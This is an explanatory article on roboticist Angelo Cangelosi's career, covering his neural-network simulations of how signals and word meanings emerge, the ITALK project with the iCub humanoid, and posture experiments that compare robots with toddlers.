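# Angelo Cangelosi: a career from simulated language evolution to robots that learn words

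## Training in Rome and Genoa, and the first simulations of language

Angelo Cangelosi is a cognitive scientist and roboticist. He is Professor of Machine Learning and Robotics at the University of Manchester, where he founded and co-directs the Manchester Centre for Robotics and AI. He trained as a psychologist, and most of his work is about how words get their meaning. In an introduction to one of his lectures, the robotics site Robohub (2014) described the problem as how symbols and language arise out of what a body senses and does. Cangelosi has studied it by building artificial learners, at first simulated creatures with a handful of neurons and later humanoid robots, and seeing under what conditions they come to use words.

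In 1990, Stevan Harnad set out what cognitive scientists call the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols can have meaning for a system itself when defining them only by other symbols never ends. Someone who knows no Hungarian and has only a Hungarian dictionary can look up a word, then the words in its definition, and so on, without ever finding out what any of them refers to. Harnad (2002), in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language*, argued that at least some words must first attach to categories that the learner has acquired in another way, chiefly by trial and error with the things themselves. Embodiment is the related view that thought and language depend on having a body that perceives and acts. In a simulation, the body can be very simple. It needs a position in space, senses with a limited range, a few possible movements, and surroundings in which those movements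 have consequences.

Cangelosi's early simulations combine neural networks with genetic algorithms. A neural network is a program of connected units whose connection strengths, or weights, determine how inputs become outputs. Learning or simulated evolution finds the weights, rather than a programmer setting them by hand. A genetic algorithm is a search method that simulates evolution by copying the best-scoring candidates in a population, with small random changes, over many generations. When the candidates are neural networks, the "genes" can be the list of weights.

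### Psychology, and Parisi's group in Rome

Cangelosi took a degree in general and experimental psychology at the University of Rome La Sapienza on 11 December 1991, and a PhD in psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Genoa on 10 June 1997. Both dates come from his University of Manchester profile. The ranking site Academic Influence wrongly lists his PhD as being from Plymouth. Cangelosi's own publications cite the Genoa thesis, *Towards new computational models of language: The ecological neural networks*, and an older Lifeboat Foundation biography also gives Genoa and 1997.

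Between the two degrees he worked with Domenico Parisi and Stefano Nolfi at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council (CNR) in Rome. The exact years are less certain than the places. Neurotree, an academic family tree that its users edit, dates the Rome work to 1992–1997. It also lists research with Alberto Greco at Genoa (1993–1997), with Jeffrey Elman and William Kristan at the University of California San Diego (1994–1995), and with Harnad at Southampton (1996). A biography from ICAR-CNR, another CNR institute, confirms the visits to San Diego and Southampton but gives no dates.

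Parisi held the chair of psycholinguistics at the University of Rome before directing the CNR institute from 1987 to 1995, according to Academia Europaea. Gianluca Baldassarre, who started working with him there in the late 1990s, credits him with helping to bring neural networks to Italy. Parisi's group simulated organisms that each had a neural network for a brain, lived in an environment with things to eat or avoid, and left offspring according to how well they did. In *Simulating the Evolutionary Emergence of Language* (2006), Parisi argued that theories about the origin of language are mostly verbal and too loose to yield predictions that everyone accepts. He wrote that a theory in the form of a program has to be precise or it will not run, and its results are its predictions. Some critics complained that such models leave out nearly everything. Parisi replied that all theories simplify,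 so critics should judge each model by whether it leaves out the wrong things.

The group also studied much besides language. In *Cell division and migration in a 'genotype' for neural networks* (1994), Cangelosi, Parisi and Nolfi evolved instructions for growing a network instead of evolving its weights directly. The paper lists the Rome institute's postal address and a San Diego email address for Cangelosi, which fits Neurotree's dates. Each organism began as a single egg cell carrying 16 rules of the form "replace a cell of type 5 with one of type 2 and one of type 14". Five rounds of division produced up to 32 neurons, which then grew connections. The grown organism had to find food when hungry and water when thirsty. For about 100 generations, the best organisms found food and ignored water. They then became moderately good at finding water, and after about generation 300 they managed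 both. Progress came in jumps because a mutation in an early rule could rebuild half the network, which usually made the organism worse but occasionally improved it.

In *Heterochrony and Adaptation in Developing Neural Networks* (1999), Cangelosi took this further with genes that switch one another on and off. He did the research in San Diego's Department of Cognitive Science and thanked Elman for his contribution. The organisms first evolved to collect food, then had to cope with dangerous objects scattered among it. In 10 of 12 runs they adapted, collecting on average 20 pieces of food for every 2 dangerous objects they touched. One of their inputs could directly indicate whether an object was food or dangerous, whereas the organisms in the language simulations had to work that out themselves or hear it from another organism.

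### The mushroom world

Cangelosi and Parisi, in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks* (1998), placed each organism in a grid of 20 by 20 cells holding 10 edible and 10 poisonous mushrooms. A string of ten binary digits represented each mushroom's appearance. Edible mushrooms were variants of 1111100000 with one digit flipped, and poisonous ones were variants of 0000011111. No two edible mushrooms looked the same, so an organism had to learn a category. An organism ate a mushroom by stepping on its cell. It lived for 750 time steps, and every 50 steps the program set out 20 new mushrooms.

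The network had 14 input units, 5 hidden units and 5 output units. One input gave the direction of the nearest mushroom, ten gave its appearance, and three carried a signal from outside. Two outputs controlled movement (a step forward, a turn left or right, or nothing), and three emitted a signal. The three binary units allowed eight signals, from 000 to 111, none of which had a meaning at the start.

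Signals were useful because the organisms had limited sight. An organism could always tell the direction of the nearest mushroom, but it could see the mushroom's appearance only from one of the eight neighbouring cells. From further away, the ten appearance inputs were all zero. Without signals, the organism had to walk up to every mushroom to find out whether it was worth eating.

Each edible mushroom added 10 units of energy and each poisonous one took away 11. An organism that ate both kinds in equal numbers therefore lost a little energy, and only one that discriminated between them could gain energy. In a test at generation 1,000, a good organism collected on average 28 edible mushrooms and one poisonous one, which comes to 28 × 10 − 1 × 11 = 269 units.

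The population started as 100 networks with random weights. At the end of each generation the program ranked them by energy. The top 20 left five offspring each, and the other 80 left none. An offspring had one parent and inherited its weights, except that random changes altered a tenth of them. This went on for 1,000 generations, and Cangelosi and Parisi ran everything five times for each of three kinds of population:

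| Population | Signal the organism receives | Average energy at the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No language | None (the signal inputs stay at a neutral 0.5) | A little over 150 |
| Supplied language | 100 for edible and 010 for poisonous, always correct | More than 250 |
| Evolved language | Whatever another organism's network emits | More than 250 |

In the third population, the program picked another organism at random at every time step and put it beside the first to act as a speaker. The speaker could see the mushroom's appearance at any distance, and it only emitted a signal, which went straight into the first organism's three signal inputs. Nothing guaranteed that the signal would be useful, and in the first generations it was noise. Energy rose less smoothly than in the population with a supplied language, but the two finished at about the same level.

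Cangelosi and Parisi gave each organism a naming test, recording the 80 signals it produced for all 20 mushrooms in four positions. In the run they describe in detail, most of the population came to emit 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones. Other runs produced other pairs of signals. The link between signal and mushroom type was arbitrary, as it is for human words, and most members of a population shared it.

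### Why speak, if only the listener gains?

The evolution of good listeners is easy to explain, because an organism that responds correctly to a good signal eats better and leaves more offspring. The speaker gains nothing by signaling and may even lose by it, since it competes with the listener for one of the 20 breeding places. Selection should therefore have no effect on good speaking or work against it, and without good speakers, listeners would have no useful signals to respond to.

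Cangelosi and Parisi answered that useful signalling is a by-product of categorising. A network's movement and signal outputs both depend on the same five hidden units. To approach edible mushrooms and avoid poisonous ones, the network has to turn the ten edible patterns into roughly one pattern of hidden activity, and the ten poisonous patterns into another. Selection strongly favours this because the organism depends on it to feed itself. Once the hidden units respond in two distinct ways, the signal units connected to them tend to do so too, even if the connecting weights are more or less random.

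The population without language offered a way to test this. Its members produced signals like all the others, but the program discarded them, so selection could not have acted on the signals. If the by-product account is right, the signals should improve anyway. Cangelosi and Parisi scored them with an index that combined how much the signals for edible mushrooms differed from those for poisonous ones with how far the whole population concentrated on a few of the eight possible signals. In the run they plotted, the index improved from about generation 450, just when the organisms' energy rose sharply. Around generation 950, the signals got worse for a while with no loss of energy. Cangelosi and Parisi attributed this to random drift in weights that nothing constrained.

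This is good evidence that useful signals can appear without any reward for speaking, though the plot shows only one population. They also reported a correlation of 0.71 between energy and signal quality in the five runs where language evolved. The correlation is weaker evidence, because good signals directly help listeners eat in those runs, so energy and signal quality would rise together whatever had made the speakers signal well.

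A later experiment from the same institute gave less encouraging results on whether such signals last once listeners depend on them. In *How can we explain the emergence of a language* (2005), Mirolli and Parisi reduced the mushroom world to a corridor of 11 cells with a mushroom at the far end. Every step used energy, so an organism could score above 55% of the maximum only if signals spared it from walking up to look at each poisonous mushroom.

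The populations went through a repeating cycle. While the organisms ignored signals, signal quality slowly improved, as the by-product account predicts. Then listeners began to rely on the signals, and scores rose well above 55%. Bad speakers now had the advantage, because they benefited from other organisms' honest signals while their own misled competitors. They spread, the signals became useless, scores fell, and the cycle began again. Averaged over ten runs, scores stayed around 65%, not much above what an organism could achieve without language.

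Mirolli and Parisi concluded that the 1998 account "might be only part of the explanation". Categorising can make one individual's signals consistent, but it doesn't explain why a hundred individuals would agree on the same signals. For that they need similar weights, which means similar genes. Perhaps the 1998 population was more inbred, but this is hard to judge from the set-ups alone. Breeding from only 20 single parents should have made that population more uniform, but the 1998 simulation also altered a tenth of the weights at every birth, while the 2005 one altered about one in a thousand. Mirolli and Parisi had only preliminary results on this question.

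They did find conditions under which signalling held up. When the speaker was the listener's full sibling in as few as one trial in ten, the language did nearly as well as when it was always a sibling, because good speaking then helped relatives likely to carry the same genes. Signals also became steadier when the speaker called out only once and the listener had to repeat the signal to itself all the way down the corridor, because an organism that signalled badly then misled itself. Instead of inheriting fixed weights, the organisms in a third version inherited a readiness to learn from their parents. Good signalling spread there too, since an organism that failed to learn its parent's signals generally failed to learn its parent's foraging as well.

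By 2006 Parisi was stating flatly that language will not evolve in the original scenario, which seems to contradict the paper he published with Cangelosi in 1998. *Producer biases and kin selection in the evolution of communication* (2010) reconciles the two by separating the origin of signalling from its survival. A bias that makes producers emit useful signals before anybody listens can start communication, and communicating mainly with kin can then sustain it. On that reading, the by-product idea was right about how signals begin, but the 1998 paper used it to explain too much.

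Cangelosi and Parisi put "language" in quotation marks in their title and described what had evolved as closer to animal communication than to human language. It consisted of two one-word signals, which had no internal structure or syntax. The organisms inherited these signals rather than learning them. The network's layout did not represent any particular brain. Cangelosi and Parisi did suggest that the signals were grounded in Harnad's sense, because the organisms produced and understood them while dealing with simulated mushrooms.

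They said the missing step was for networks to combine signals into complex ones. Cangelosi, by then at Plymouth, took this up with Harnad. They used the same mushrooms to study what they called symbolic theft, which is learning a category from a description made of words that are already grounded. Cangelosi also kept working with Parisi, and in 2018, three years before Parisi's death, they published an article in Italian on the importance of starting with baby robots.

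## Plymouth, 1997 to 2007: learning categories from descriptions

Cangelosi moved to the University of Plymouth in 1997, apparently in September, about three months after receiving his doctorate. He led the Adaptive Behaviour and Cognition research group from its start in Plymouth's School of Computing in 2002. In *Evolving Cognitive Systems* (2005), he listed the group's main outside partners, most of whom he knew from his training: Parisi and Nolfi at the CNR in Rome, Alberto Greco at Genoa, and Harnad, by then at the University of Quebec at Montreal. The group modelled how language depends on perception and action, on topics ranging from the evolution of signals to the meaning of spatial words such as "in".

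Also in 2002, Cangelosi and Parisi published *Simulating the Evolution of Language*, an edited survey of computer models of how language began. One of its main themes was that language depends closely on nonlinguistic abilities. Cangelosi had already worked on a specific version of this idea in an experiment with Harnad that shaped much of what the Plymouth group did next.

### Toil and theft

The organisms in the 1998 simulation could signal that a mushroom was edible or poisonous, but they could not combine signals to describe a new kind of mushroom. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad (2000) asked what a learner would gain from such descriptions. They compared learning a category by trial and error with corrective feedback, which they called sensorimotor toil, and learning it from a description, which they called symbolic theft. Someone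 who knows horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from the words "striped" and "horse". They called this theft because the learner benefits from someone else's work, though they added that it usually harms no one.

Their simulated foragers lived on a grid of the same size as in 1998, with 40 mushrooms, ten of each of four kinds. Two features determined what a forager should do:

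| Kind | Black-spotted top (A) | Dark stalk (B) | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | No | No | Nothing |
| A0 | Yes | No | Eat |
| 0B | No | Yes | Mark |
| AB | Yes | Yes | Eat, mark and return |

In the story behind these rules, mushrooms with dark stalks give off a painful toxin, and digging at the spot blocks the pain and marks the place. More AB mushrooms will soon appear wherever one grows, so the forager benefits from returning. Each mushroom also had three irrelevant features that the forager had to learn to ignore.

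A forager's neural network had five hidden units between its inputs and outputs. One input gave the direction of the nearest mushroom, five gave the mushroom's features, and three carried calls from another forager. Two outputs controlled movement, three controlled the actions, and three produced the forager's own calls: EAT, MARK and RETURN.

Unlike the organisms of 1998, these foragers learned during their lives. After a forager acted, the program compared the forager's actions and calls with the correct ones and adjusted the weights to reduce the error, a method called backpropagation. The forager also practised repeating calls it heard. Selection across generations worked as it had in 1998. Offspring did not inherit what their parents had learned, so every generation had to learn about the mushrooms from scratch.

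For 200 generations, all foragers learned to eat and mark by toil, each over a life of 2,000 actions. Cangelosi and Harnad then ran ten more generations with a second life-stage of another 2,000 actions, in which the foragers learned to return. "Toilers" saw the mushrooms' features but heard no calls, while "thieves" heard the calls EAT and MARK but didn't see the features. Thieves had to learn to return to mushrooms with both names.

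Across ten runs, the best 20 thieves correctly returned to an average of 54.7 AB mushrooms, about 24% more than the best 20 toilers, who averaged 44.1. Cangelosi and Harnad then mixed 50 thieves with 50 toilers and let selection act on them together. In fewer than ten generations, the whole population consisted of thieves.

The foragers competed only for the chance to breed. Each had a world to itself, so a thief never took a mushroom that the caller might have eaten. The paper's abstract states that theft "always" beats toil, but a note at the end gives an exception. In further simulations by Emma Smith and Gianni Valenti, where mushrooms were scarce and a caller risked losing its mushroom to the listener, toil beat theft and the foragers stopped calling. Calling only to relatives did better than calling to everyone, much as in Mirolli and Parisi's corridor.

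The thieves also had more help than the word "theft" suggests, because the program corrected their attempts to return just as it corrected the toilers'. The two groups differed in their input. Toilers saw up to eight varieties of AB mushroom, depending on the three irrelevant features, whereas thieves heard the same names for all of them. Unsurprisingly, a network learns faster from two relevant signals than from five features of which three are useless. Still, this is arguably why names are valuable, because whoever named the mushroom had already filtered out the irrelevant features.

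### What theft changes inside the network

Cangelosi and Harnad also measured how learning changed the networks' internal representations. They treated the activity of the five hidden units as a point in a five-dimensional space, so that mushrooms the network represented as similar lay close together. In people, learning a category can make its members look more alike and members of different categories look less alike, an effect psychologists call categorical perception.

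The networks showed the same effect. The average spread among eat-only mushrooms fell from 0.32 before learning to 0.14 after the foragers had learned to eat and mark, and to 0.12 once they had also learned to return by toil. The distance between AB mushrooms and eat-only ones rose from 0.42 to 1.01 in the first life-stage, then to 1.10 in foragers that learned to return by toil and 1.25 in those that learned by theft. Cangelosi and Harnad concluded that a description can change how a learner represents the world, and compared this to Benjamin Lee Whorf's idea that language influences how the world looks to us.

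The comparison between toil and theft is less secure than the general effect. The thieves' figures appear to come from networks given calls as input, while the toilers' networks were given features. Some of the extra separation may therefore come from the calls being cleaner input.

### Why some toil is unavoidable

Cangelosi and Harnad argued that a learner cannot acquire all its categories by theft because of the symbol grounding problem. A learner with nothing but descriptions would be in the same position as the reader with only a Hungarian dictionary. It must first learn some categories by toil or inherit them through evolution. Cangelosi and Harnad proposed that language was an advantage because, once a species had names for its first categories, its members could combine those names to pass on new categories, sparing others the effort of learning them directly.

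The simulation illustrates the need for toil but does not test it. Because the thieves received corrections, a network might have learned to return whenever it heard both EAT and MARK, even if it had never learned what they referred to. Cangelosi and Harnad did not report a run in which thieves skipped the first life-stage. Such a run would have shown how much the thieves' earlier toil contributed. The claim that toil must come first therefore depends on the argument about definitions.

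### Can a toy world explain the origin of language?

Wagner, Reggia and colleagues (2003) reviewed about 60 simulations in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* and wrote that a lack of controls was a common problem in the field. They concluded that simple shared signals emerge easily, but that the models had shed little light on syntax. They also noted that many researchers consider supervised learning, in which a program supplies the right answers, a biologically implausible account of how language is learned.

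The review by Wagner and colleagues examines a mushroom simulation that Cangelosi published in 1999, though not the theft experiment. The simulated agents had to approach three edible kinds of mushroom in different ways and avoid three poisonous kinds. Their signals had two parts, one produced by a group of six units and the other by a group of two. In 7 of 18 populations, the larger group came to name the kind of mushroom and the smaller one to indicate whether to approach or avoid it, rather like a noun and a verb. Wagner and colleagues pointed out that the grouping of the units had biased the networks towards this result. Because the designers of such models built in most of the structure, the models could not explain how structure first arose.

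The same objection applies more strongly to the theft experiment. Cangelosi and Harnad decided in advance which three calls existed and what each one meant. Each feature had its own input unit, so the foragers did not have to pick out a dark stalk from an image. The "description" was two calls heard at once, with no word order. The feedback on actions roughly resembles what happens in nature, where an animal that eats the wrong mushroom may get sick. But the program also corrected the foragers' calls, and nothing in nature could do that before a language existed.

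In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), Taddeo and Floridi made a more basic objection. They required that a system develop the meanings of its symbols with none built in and none supplied from outside. They applied this test to a related experiment by Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad, in which a network with a simulated retina learned to sort and name shapes such as squares and rectangles. The network then learned from combinations of names that a square, for example, is "symmetric". Taddeo and Floridi argued that the meanings came from the trainer, who already knew which shapes were squares. They accepted that such systems can work, but denied that the systems solve the symbol grounding problem.

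Children also learn words from people who already know them, so a knowledgeable teacher is no great fault in a model of how someone learns an existing language. It is a much bigger fault in a model of how language began, because the first speakers had nobody to teach them. The theft experiment gives a plausible reason why language would spread once names existed and food was plentiful, but it does much less to explain where the names, or the ability to combine them, came from.

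Cangelosi and Harnad anticipated part of this criticism. They asked whether a "3-bit toy world" could explain anything about human language, and answered that the only way to find out was to build larger and more realistic models. In the meantime, they wanted their hypothesis to compete with other simple accounts of the origin of language, such as those based on toolmaking or hunting.

In *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, Cangelosi (2011) divided the problem into three parts. He thought researchers had made good progress on the first two, how an agent links symbols to things and how a group comes to share those symbols. He thought the third, how agents develop relationships among symbols, as in syntax, had "not really been solved at all". He did not answer Taddeo and Floridi in that paper, but he conceded much of what Wagner and colleagues had said about structure.

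### From pictures to robots

The thieves were scored while hearing calls. A harder test is whether a learner can recognise on sight something it knows only from a description. In Cangelosi's example, someone who has seen horses and horns should recognise a unicorn from the words "horse with a horn". He and his colleagues called this grounding transfer, in which meaning passes from directly learned words to new words defined by combining them.

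Riga, Cangelosi and Greco tested it in 2004 with a network given images that combined three shapes and three colours. One part of the network grouped the images without labels, and another then learned the names of the shapes and colours. Next, the network learned names for whole objects only from descriptions of their shape and colour. When first shown pictures of these objects, it named them correctly. Taddeo and Floridi would not accept even the unlabelled grouping as meaning the network had made for itself, since a designer chooses the network's biases and checks whether its groups make sense. But the test shows that the new names had become connected to the network's visual input as well as to other names.

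In these models, an action was at most a unit switching on. Cangelosi wanted a more accurate treatment of the body, because psychologists were finding that people's understanding of sentences interacts with their own movements. In one experiment, people were faster to judge sentences about something moving towards them when they had to respond by moving a hand towards themselves.

In early work with Davide Marocco, a visiting researcher from the CNR, Cangelosi evolved simulated robot arms that could tell a sphere from a cube by touch and signal which one it was. Cangelosi, Riga and colleagues reported in *Language Emergence and Grounding in Sensorimotor Agents and Robots* (2004) that stable signals appeared mostly when parents signalled to their offspring, and when the arms had evolved to handle the objects before any signalling began.

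### Learning GRAB from words

In *An Embodied Model for Sensorimotor Grounding and Grounding Transfer*, Cangelosi and Riga (2006) then tried grounding transfer with actions. They simulated two robots, a demonstrator and an imitator, each with two jointed arms and a base on four wheels. They programmed the demonstrator by hand. The imitator had a neural network with an input unit for each word and outputs that set the forces on its joints and wheels.

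In the first stage, toil, the imitator learned eight basic actions, such as CLOSE_LEFT_ARM, LIFT_RIGHT_ARM and MOVE_FORWARD. At every time step, the program compared the imitator's joint angles with the demonstrator's and calculated the forces that would bring them closer together. Backpropagation trained the network to produce those forces when it received the action's name.

Next came a description: GRAB is CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM. The network learned from it as follows:

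1. It received the word CLOSE_LEFT_ARM and produced the forces for that movement. The program recorded them for 100 time steps without moving the arm.
2. It received the word GRAB, and backpropagation adjusted its weights to make its output more like the recorded forces.
3. It repeated both steps with CLOSE_RIGHT_ARM.

After many repetitions, the word GRAB made the robot push both arms towards an object and hold it, although the demonstrator had never shown it this action. From another description, "CARRY is GRAB and MOVE_FORWARD", the robot then learned to hold the object and drive forward.

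This comes closer to learning from words alone than the mushroom experiment did. There, the thieves got feedback from the program on whether they had been right to return, whereas the imitator got its training targets for GRAB from what it had already learned about the two simpler words. The imitator's design still helped it. The hidden units were divided into four pairs, each connected to its own group of motors, because earlier work had found that networks needed such divisions to combine action words.

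Cangelosi and Riga ran the experiment ten times, and the robots learned all 16 actions each time. The average error in the final posture was 0.08 for the eight basic actions, 0.05 for five actions such as GRAB, and 0.09 for three second-level actions such as CARRY. The movements leading to the final posture were less accurate, especially for the second-level actions, with the robots taking a less direct path.

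The experiment was a step towards physical robots because the robot now had to respond to a word by controlling a body over time. The simulator modelled joints, collisions and friction, so the robot could grab an object only by applying suitable forces to several joints for 100 time steps. Cangelosi and Riga also thought that people who can't program could teach a robot new tasks by describing them. But the vocabulary was tiny, and the software discarded the words "is" and "and". The imitator also got the demonstrator's joint angles directly from the program, whereas a physical robot learning from a person would have to work out the person's posture from sensor data.

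## ITALK, the iCub robot and the Plymouth robotics centre

In 2008, Cangelosi began a four-year project to teach a physical robot to talk. The project was in developmental robotics, a field in which researchers use what psychologists know about how children learn to build robots that acquire skills in stages. Instead of programming a skill such as naming objects directly, they give the robot a body and some general ways of learning, and it develops the skill by acting on things and interacting with people. Psychologists can benefit too, because researchers can change a robot's early experience in ways that would be unthinkable with a child, and can inspect its neural network afterwards.

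### The iCub

The robot was an iCub, an open-source humanoid about one metre tall, built for research on cognition. A consortium of 11 European research centres, coordinated from the University of Genoa, designed it from scratch. According to RobotCub's *Final Activity Report* (2010), the EU-funded work cost €8.5 million, about a quarter of which was for giving copies of the robot to other laboratories. "Cub" stands for "Cognitive Universal Body" and alludes to the "man-cub" of *The Jungle Book*.

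The iCub is the size of a three- or four-year-old child and can move in 53 independent ways. Its designers wanted to study how handling objects contributes to thinking, so they gave 41 of these movements to the head, torso, arms and hands, including nine to each hand. With its original legs, the robot could only crawl and sit. It has cameras, microphones, and sensors for touch and balance. Anyone may use and modify its design and software.

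Sources disagree about when Plymouth received its iCub. *Plymouth, Hertfordshire*, published in Times Higher Education on 6 March 2008, reported that the robot "has been delivered". Plymouth University's *Environment template (REF5)*, part of its submission to the 2014 national research assessment, gives March 2009. The later date is almost certainly right, because BBC News had reported a week before the Times Higher Education article that the robot would arrive the following year.

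### ITALK's partners and hypothesis

ITALK, short for Integration and Transfer of Action and Language Knowledge in Robots, ran from 1 March 2008 to 29 February 2012. Plymouth led the bid, which beat 31 others, and Cangelosi coordinated the project. A project summary, *ITALK*, puts the total cost at €8.16 million, of which the EU paid €6.25 million. CORDIS's *Robot learns to speak*, the EU's own record of the project, shows how the partners divided the EU money, and ISTC-CNR's *ITALK* lists their research groups:

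| Partner | Research group | EU funding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Italian Institute of Technology | Humanoid robotics | €1.63 million |
| University of Plymouth | Robotics and neural systems | €1.43 million |
| National Research Council (CNR), Rome | Robotics and artificial life | €1.00 million |
| University of Bielefeld | Applied computer science | €0.87 million |
| University of Hertfordshire | Adaptive systems | €0.85 million |
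| University of Southern Denmark | Business communication and information science | €0.45 million |
| RIKEN Brain Science Institute, Japan | Behaviour and dynamic cognition | €0.03 million |

Cangelosi had trained in the Rome group, and an ITALK Consortium flyer lists Parisi, Nolfi and Mirolli among the researchers.

The project's main hypothesis was that action, concepts and social interaction develop in parallel and together make language possible, and that language then helps those abilities develop further. For example, a child who can pick up a cup and follow an adult's gaze can more easily learn the word "cup", and knowing the word may then help the child learn from what adults say about cups. The flyer cites Cangelosi and Harnad's theft experiment among its evidence, but that experiment concerned only the last part of this cycle, where existing words help a learner acquire a new category.

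At the start, the researchers planned for the iCub to fit shapes into holes, nest cups and stack blocks, then learn to describe what it was doing in phrases such as "robot puts stick on cube". In CORDIS's *EU-funded project to teach robot toddler to talk*, Chrystopher Nehaniv of Hertfordshire expected a "positive feedback cycle" between language and other abilities. Through this cycle, the robot would also master basic grammar such as negation.

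### Results from the partner teams

*The ITALK Project* (Broz, Nehaniv and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the results in the order that infants reach the corresponding stages, up to about age two. One of the earliest stages is the change from babbling to first words, which the Hertfordshire team studied with an iCub and 34 volunteers from outside the project (Lyon, Nehaniv and Saunders, 2012, *Interactive Language Learning by Robots*). The team asked the volunteers to talk to the robot as if it were a small child and teach it the names of colours and shapes. Each volunteer had two four-minute sessions.

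The robot began by babbling random English syllables. A speech recogniser turned the teacher's speech into a stream of sounds with no word boundaries, and the program counted every syllable the stream could contain. From "a red box" it would extract "red" and "box", but also "ar" and "ed". The more often a syllable occurred, the more likely the robot was to babble it. If the teacher then said something like "well done", the program picked one syllable from the robot's last utterance and stored it as a word, which made the robot use it more often.

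Over all the sessions, the robot uttered 79 of the words its teachers were trying to teach, but it stored only 25. In four cases the program picked the wrong syllable, and in the other 50 the teacher missed the word among the babble. The robot also stored 55 non-words and 22 irrelevant words such as "this", partly because some teachers praised whatever it said.

Simple counting worked as well as it did because people tend to say informative words such as "red" in much the same way each time, so the count for one syllable keeps rising. They vary far more in how they say words such as "and", for which an earlier study had found 80 different pronunciations in four hours of telephone conversation, so the counts for those words are spread over many syllables. Infants could plausibly pick out useful words by counting syllables in this way, but the robot learned only the sounds of words and did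 not link "red" to a red block. Lyon and colleagues had deliberately set meaning aside to study one mechanism at a time.

Nolfi's group in Rome worked on combining words with actions by training neural networks, in simulation, to carry out physical skills and respond to commands. Without further training, the networks then responded to new commands with behaviour they had never produced. They could interpret a new command from its parts, whereas the robot in Cangelosi and Riga's experiment needed a description to learn what GRAB meant. Broz and colleagues give no success rates for the Rome experiment.

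The Bielefeld team studied how people teach, using recordings of parents with their children to develop a measure of how far a person is behaving like a tutor. People did not start tutoring a robot that looked at whatever stood out most in its surroundings. The team then made the robot look and reach in response to what the person was doing, and this changed how people taught. Kerstin Fischer, at Southern Denmark, similarly found that people's behaviour depended much more on whether a robot acted like an infant than on whether it looked like one. This is the review's best evidence for the social part of ITALK's hypothesis, but it concerns how well people teach, and better teaching does not necessarily mean that the robot learns more.

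For the final demonstration, the partners combined several of their systems in one iCub, which learned from a human tutor in three stages. It first learned names for objects while performing simple actions on them. It then learned words for actions and properties as the tutor described what the robot was doing. Finally, it learned some simple grammar and how to build complex actions from simple ones. The demonstration showed that the systems could work together, but Broz and colleagues report no measurements from it. They also report no comparison with a robot that lacked one of the abilities, which a test of the hypothesis would need.

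They also conceded that it is unclear whether language requires the other abilities to develop alongside it. Children with motor impairments or autism often have language difficulties, which suggests a connection, but many of these children eventually acquire full language.

### How posture affects word learning

Plymouth's work in ITALK included experiments on how a learner connects a name with an object. After the project ended, the group continued them with the psychologist Linda Smith and her colleagues in the United States. *Posture Affects How Robots and Infants Map Words to Objects* (Morse, Benitez and colleagues, 2015) builds on a known result about toddlers. If an adult directs a toddler's attention to the place where a toy was and says a new name, the toddler often takes the name to mean that toy, even though the toy is out of sight.

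Morse and colleagues, including Cangelosi, proposed that the toddler's posture provides the link. Their iCub had a neural network with separate parts for words, the appearance of objects, and posture, meaning the angles of the robot's eyes, head and torso. The word and object parts were not directly connected. When the robot turned left to look at a ball, the network linked the ball's appearance with the left-facing posture. If the robot later heard "modi" in that posture, the network linked the word with the posture too. Hearing "modi" again would then activate the posture and, through it, the ball's appearance. This would make the robot turn towards anything that looked like the ball, wherever it was.

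The basic experiment used a red ball and a yellow cup, with each serving as the target in half the runs:

1. The experimenter showed the robot the target 25 cm to one side and the other object 25 cm to the other side, then repeated both.
2. With nothing in view, the experimenter drew the robot's attention to the target's side and said "modi".
3. The experimenter showed both objects again in their usual places.
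4. The robot saw the two objects together in a new place. The experimenter said "modi" and recorded which object the robot turned to and reached for.

Each of the five versions of the experiment had 20 runs, and each run started from fresh random settings and included four tests. In one version, the objects swapped sides partway through the first step, so that neither was linked to a single posture. In another, the robot changed from sitting to standing, or the reverse, just for the naming. The last two versions tested interference by having the target now in view during the naming, but on the side where the robot was used to seeing the other object. The robot kept the same posture in one of these and changed it in the other.

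Earlier studies had shown that toddlers learn better when objects stay in consistent places, but nobody had tested a change of posture. The model predicted that changing posture for the naming would prevent learning in the basic task, because the word and the target would no longer share a posture. It also predicted that the change would help in the interference task, because the new posture would weaken the link to the wrong object.

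The researchers then tested 64 toddlers aged about 16 months, 16 in each of four versions of the task. The objects were a cube with moving beads and a blue garlic press. In the basic task, the experimenter hid each object in a separate bucket, tapped the bucket holding the target and said "modi" three times. The toddlers sat or stood on a parent's lap, and half changed position for the naming. Later, the experimenter put both objects in a container and asked the toddler four times to "get the modi". Guessing would give a score of 50%.

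| Task | Posture during naming | Robot correct | Toddlers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | Unchanged | 71% | 71% |
| Basic | Changed | 42% | 41% |
| Objects swap sides | Unchanged | 46% | Not tested |
| Interference | Unchanged | 42% or 36% | Significantly below 50% |
| Interference | Changed | 61% | Better than with posture unchanged, but not significantly above 50% |

The robot's score in the interference task is 42% in the paper's main text and apparently 36% in a caption. The 71% scores were significantly above chance, while the scores after a change of posture in the basic task did not differ significantly from chance. Both predictions therefore held for the toddlers, although changing posture in the interference task only reduced the confusion.

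The close agreement between robot and toddlers is less impressive because Morse and colleagues chose the learning rate that best matched the toddlers' results. However, a rate about eight times higher gave the same pattern, so the pattern did not depend on this choice. The robot's improvement in the interference task is also weaker evidence than the toddlers', because its reported statistic is significant at the usual threshold only in a one-sided test.

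It's harder to show that posture itself was responsible. Any noticeable change, such as moving to another room, might lead a toddler to treat the naming as a separate event, which could explain both results without giving posture a special role. This is a better alternative than distraction, which would not explain why standing up helped the toddlers in the interference task. Morse and colleagues acknowledge that other explanations exist, and leave open whether posture matters only to infants or to adults as well.

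Even so, the robot experiment led to a new prediction about children, which the mushroom simulations never did for any real animal. The experiment also supports a fairly specific version of embodiment, in which the body's position helps to store the link between a word and an object. But it covers only a small part of language learning. The speech recogniser supplied "modi" as a ready-made word. The Hertfordshire robot had to find its words in a stream of sound, but it never learned what they meant.

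### The Centre for Robotics and Neural Systems

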